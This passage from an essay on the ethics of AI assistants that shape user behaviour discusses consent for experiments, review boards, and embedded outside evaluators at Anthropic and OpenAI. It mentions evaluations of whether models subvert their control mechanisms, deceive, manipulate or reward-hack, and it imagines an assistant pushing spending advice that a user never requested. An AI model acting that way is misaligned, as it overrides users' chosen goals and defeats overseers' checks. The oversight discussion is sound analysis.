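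When few users share a goal, the assistant could compare a user with herself, as in a micro-randomized trial. With Helen's permission, it could skip its check-in on half of 60 evenings, chosen at random. But with 30 evenings of each kind, it could reliably detect only a large effect, roughly a drop from drinking on 68% of evenings to 32%. The check-ins might also affect the following evening, which would make their effect harder to measure. When nobody can test a program properly, the assistant should tell the user that it doesn't know whether the program works.

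Oversight is the hardest norm to transfer. Oralytics used prewritten messages, so the harm it could do was far easier to limit in advance than the harm an assistant could do in conversation with Helen. The company can still keep records, including the model version, the information it had stored about her, the company's instructions and the exact message. These would help an investigator work out whether the spending remarks came from an instruction or from the model itself. They would also create a detailed file about her drinking, so she should be able to delete it.

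The company also needs a fallback method. For the drinking program, which Helen requested, this could be a plain six o'clock reminder she had approved beforehand. The fallback for anything she didn't request should be to send no message.

### Whether strict consent discourages testing

A rule that requires review or consent only for experiments may lead a company to turn on spending advice for everyone without testing it first.

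Public opinion may push companies in the same direction. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. Lead author Michelle Meyer is a legal scholar who defended Facebook's emotion study. Most participants read about only one of three decisions: adopting policy A for everyone, adopting policy B for everyone, or randomly assigning people to A or B to find out which works better.

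In the first study, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated printing the precautions on doctors' badges 3.93 on average and putting them on posters 4.35, but rated an experiment comparing the two only 2.74. The same pattern appeared in most of the other topics tested. For example, 19% of people objected to each of two ways of encouraging employees to save for retirement, while 37% objected to testing one against the other. The researchers found no clear difference for basic income policies.

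The researchers also coded participants' comments in four of the experiments. Of those who read about a test, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy made that complaint, although nobody in those descriptions had asked for consent either.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, showed 1,955 people two policies and a test comparing them, all side by side. About 24% objected to the test but to neither policy. Of the three options, 44% ranked the test as the worst, though 37% ranked it as the best.

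Other researchers dispute how general the effect is. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued that the test should be compared with whichever policy each person liked less, and that this correction removed the effect in the seven scenarios they examined. When Heck and colleagues used that stricter comparison, the test still came out worse in four of five scenarios.

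Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis later ran one direct replication and six variations. They concluded that experiment aversion was neither generalizable nor robust, according to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the direct replication had reproduced the effect and that the variations had changed the original scenarios in several ways. It seems safe to say that some people dislike experiments on policies they would otherwise accept, and that their number depends a good deal on how the experiment is described.

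Untested policies can also be worse than they look. Meyer and colleagues discuss the educational publisher Pearson, which was criticized for randomly varying the encouraging messages in its software for math and computer science students. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. An assistant's praise for Helen's every dry evening might also backfire, and no one could tell from her gratitude. In a 2019 talk with the same title as the paper, Meyer argued that organizations able to randomize are often ethically obliged to find out what their policies do.

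This does not show that companies should test in secret. Meyer and colleagues accept that people may reasonably insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy on them. They object to asking for consent only when the policy is part of a test. A company can avoid that inconsistency by asking permission for the goal whether or not it runs an experiment. If Helen must agree to spending advice either way, the company can add one sentence asking for permission to test it.

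The company could ask for consent when a user first seeks help with drinking: "We sometimes vary the timing of check-ins to learn what works. May we include you?" This is enough for comparing check-ins at six o'clock with check-ins at eight. If some volunteers will get no check-ins for two months, the company should say so plainly, because they asked for help now. It shouldn't compare friendly messages with guilt-inducing ones at all, because the guilt-inducing messages are objectionable in themselves.

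If researchers ask for consent, people who dislike experiments will decline, so the results may not apply to them. Disclosure would also spoil some tests. For sensitive or potentially deceptive experiments, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends using a platform the researchers control, where they can get consent or, if that would confound the results, explain the study afterward. A company that runs its own assistant already controls the platform.

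### Consumer subject review boards

In *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, Calo (2013) proposed an alternative to university-style boards for reviewing company experiments. Calo, a law professor, thought that university-style boards would not suit companies, which have to move quickly, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. But he worried about what companies could do with detailed knowledge of their customers. In his example, marketers use data to learn when a woman is least able to resist her favorite junk food. Similarly, a wine seller would find the record that helps an assistant reach Helen before her first glass just as useful.

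Under his proposal, a government agency or the industry would commission a set of ethical principles modeled on the Belmont Report. Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees trained in different fields, such as law and engineering. The committee would follow rules set in advance. It could quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers, and would examine others more closely, such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund.

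Such boards would give companies some protection from scandal, and perhaps from the Federal Trade Commission if the boards were rigorous and open enough. Stanford CIS's *How To Solve the President's Big Data Challenge* suggests that the boards need not be limited to consumers. That would matter for employees whose employer supplies the assistant.

Calo's fast track would work poorly in Helen's case. The check-ins about wine and the remarks about spending are both meant to benefit her, so a committee might approve both quickly. A better rule would reserve quick approval for goals that users have chosen and require closer review of well-meant programs that nobody requested, since those are the programs most likely to be approved on good intentions.

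The boards' independence is the larger problem. Calo concedes that companies would have many opportunities to game the system, and a committee of employees may hesitate to block a feature that their employer expects to be profitable. A company could add an outside member, as US research boards must, and keep its speed and secrecy if the outsider signed a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would need to let the outsider publish how many projects the board had reviewed, changed and refused.

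### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two leading AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of frontier AI companies had called in September for pacing the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of the nonprofit METR. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

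On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Two months earlier, the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

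These evaluators could examine things Helen could not, but most of their announced work concerns other dangers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the mechanisms that control them. That question is important, but a model could pass every such test and still nag people about money.

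The work closest to this subject comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December 2026, of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers intended). The review could show that OpenAI's tests miss a model that flatters vulnerable users, but it covers the quality of the tests, not what happens to users over months. The materials Transluce expects to see include transcripts from training and evaluation runs, but it doesn't list conversations with ordinary users.

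The spending remarks might still pass a manipulation test because they are open, polite and possibly good advice. The problem is that Helen never agreed to the goal, and an evaluator would have to know what she had asked for to notice this.

The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It says it does not have employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the program falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz (2026),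 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the program doesn't meet Sam Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

Assessing influence on users would add fairly little to this work. Evaluators could check whether the training reward includes return visits or time spent, and what the company measured before it let the assistant raise new subjects. With permission from a sample of users, they could also compare the goals those users had agreed to with the advice they received. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled its details, so they could still include these questions.

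Helen would also need a way to complain. Under the Common Rule, a consent form must tell participants whom to contact about their rights, and Transluce can take a dispute to the board's safety committee. Companies could put a similar contact in an assistant's settings and let the evaluators read the complaints. If several hundred people asked why the assistant had started talking about their money, the evaluators would know to examine that behavior.
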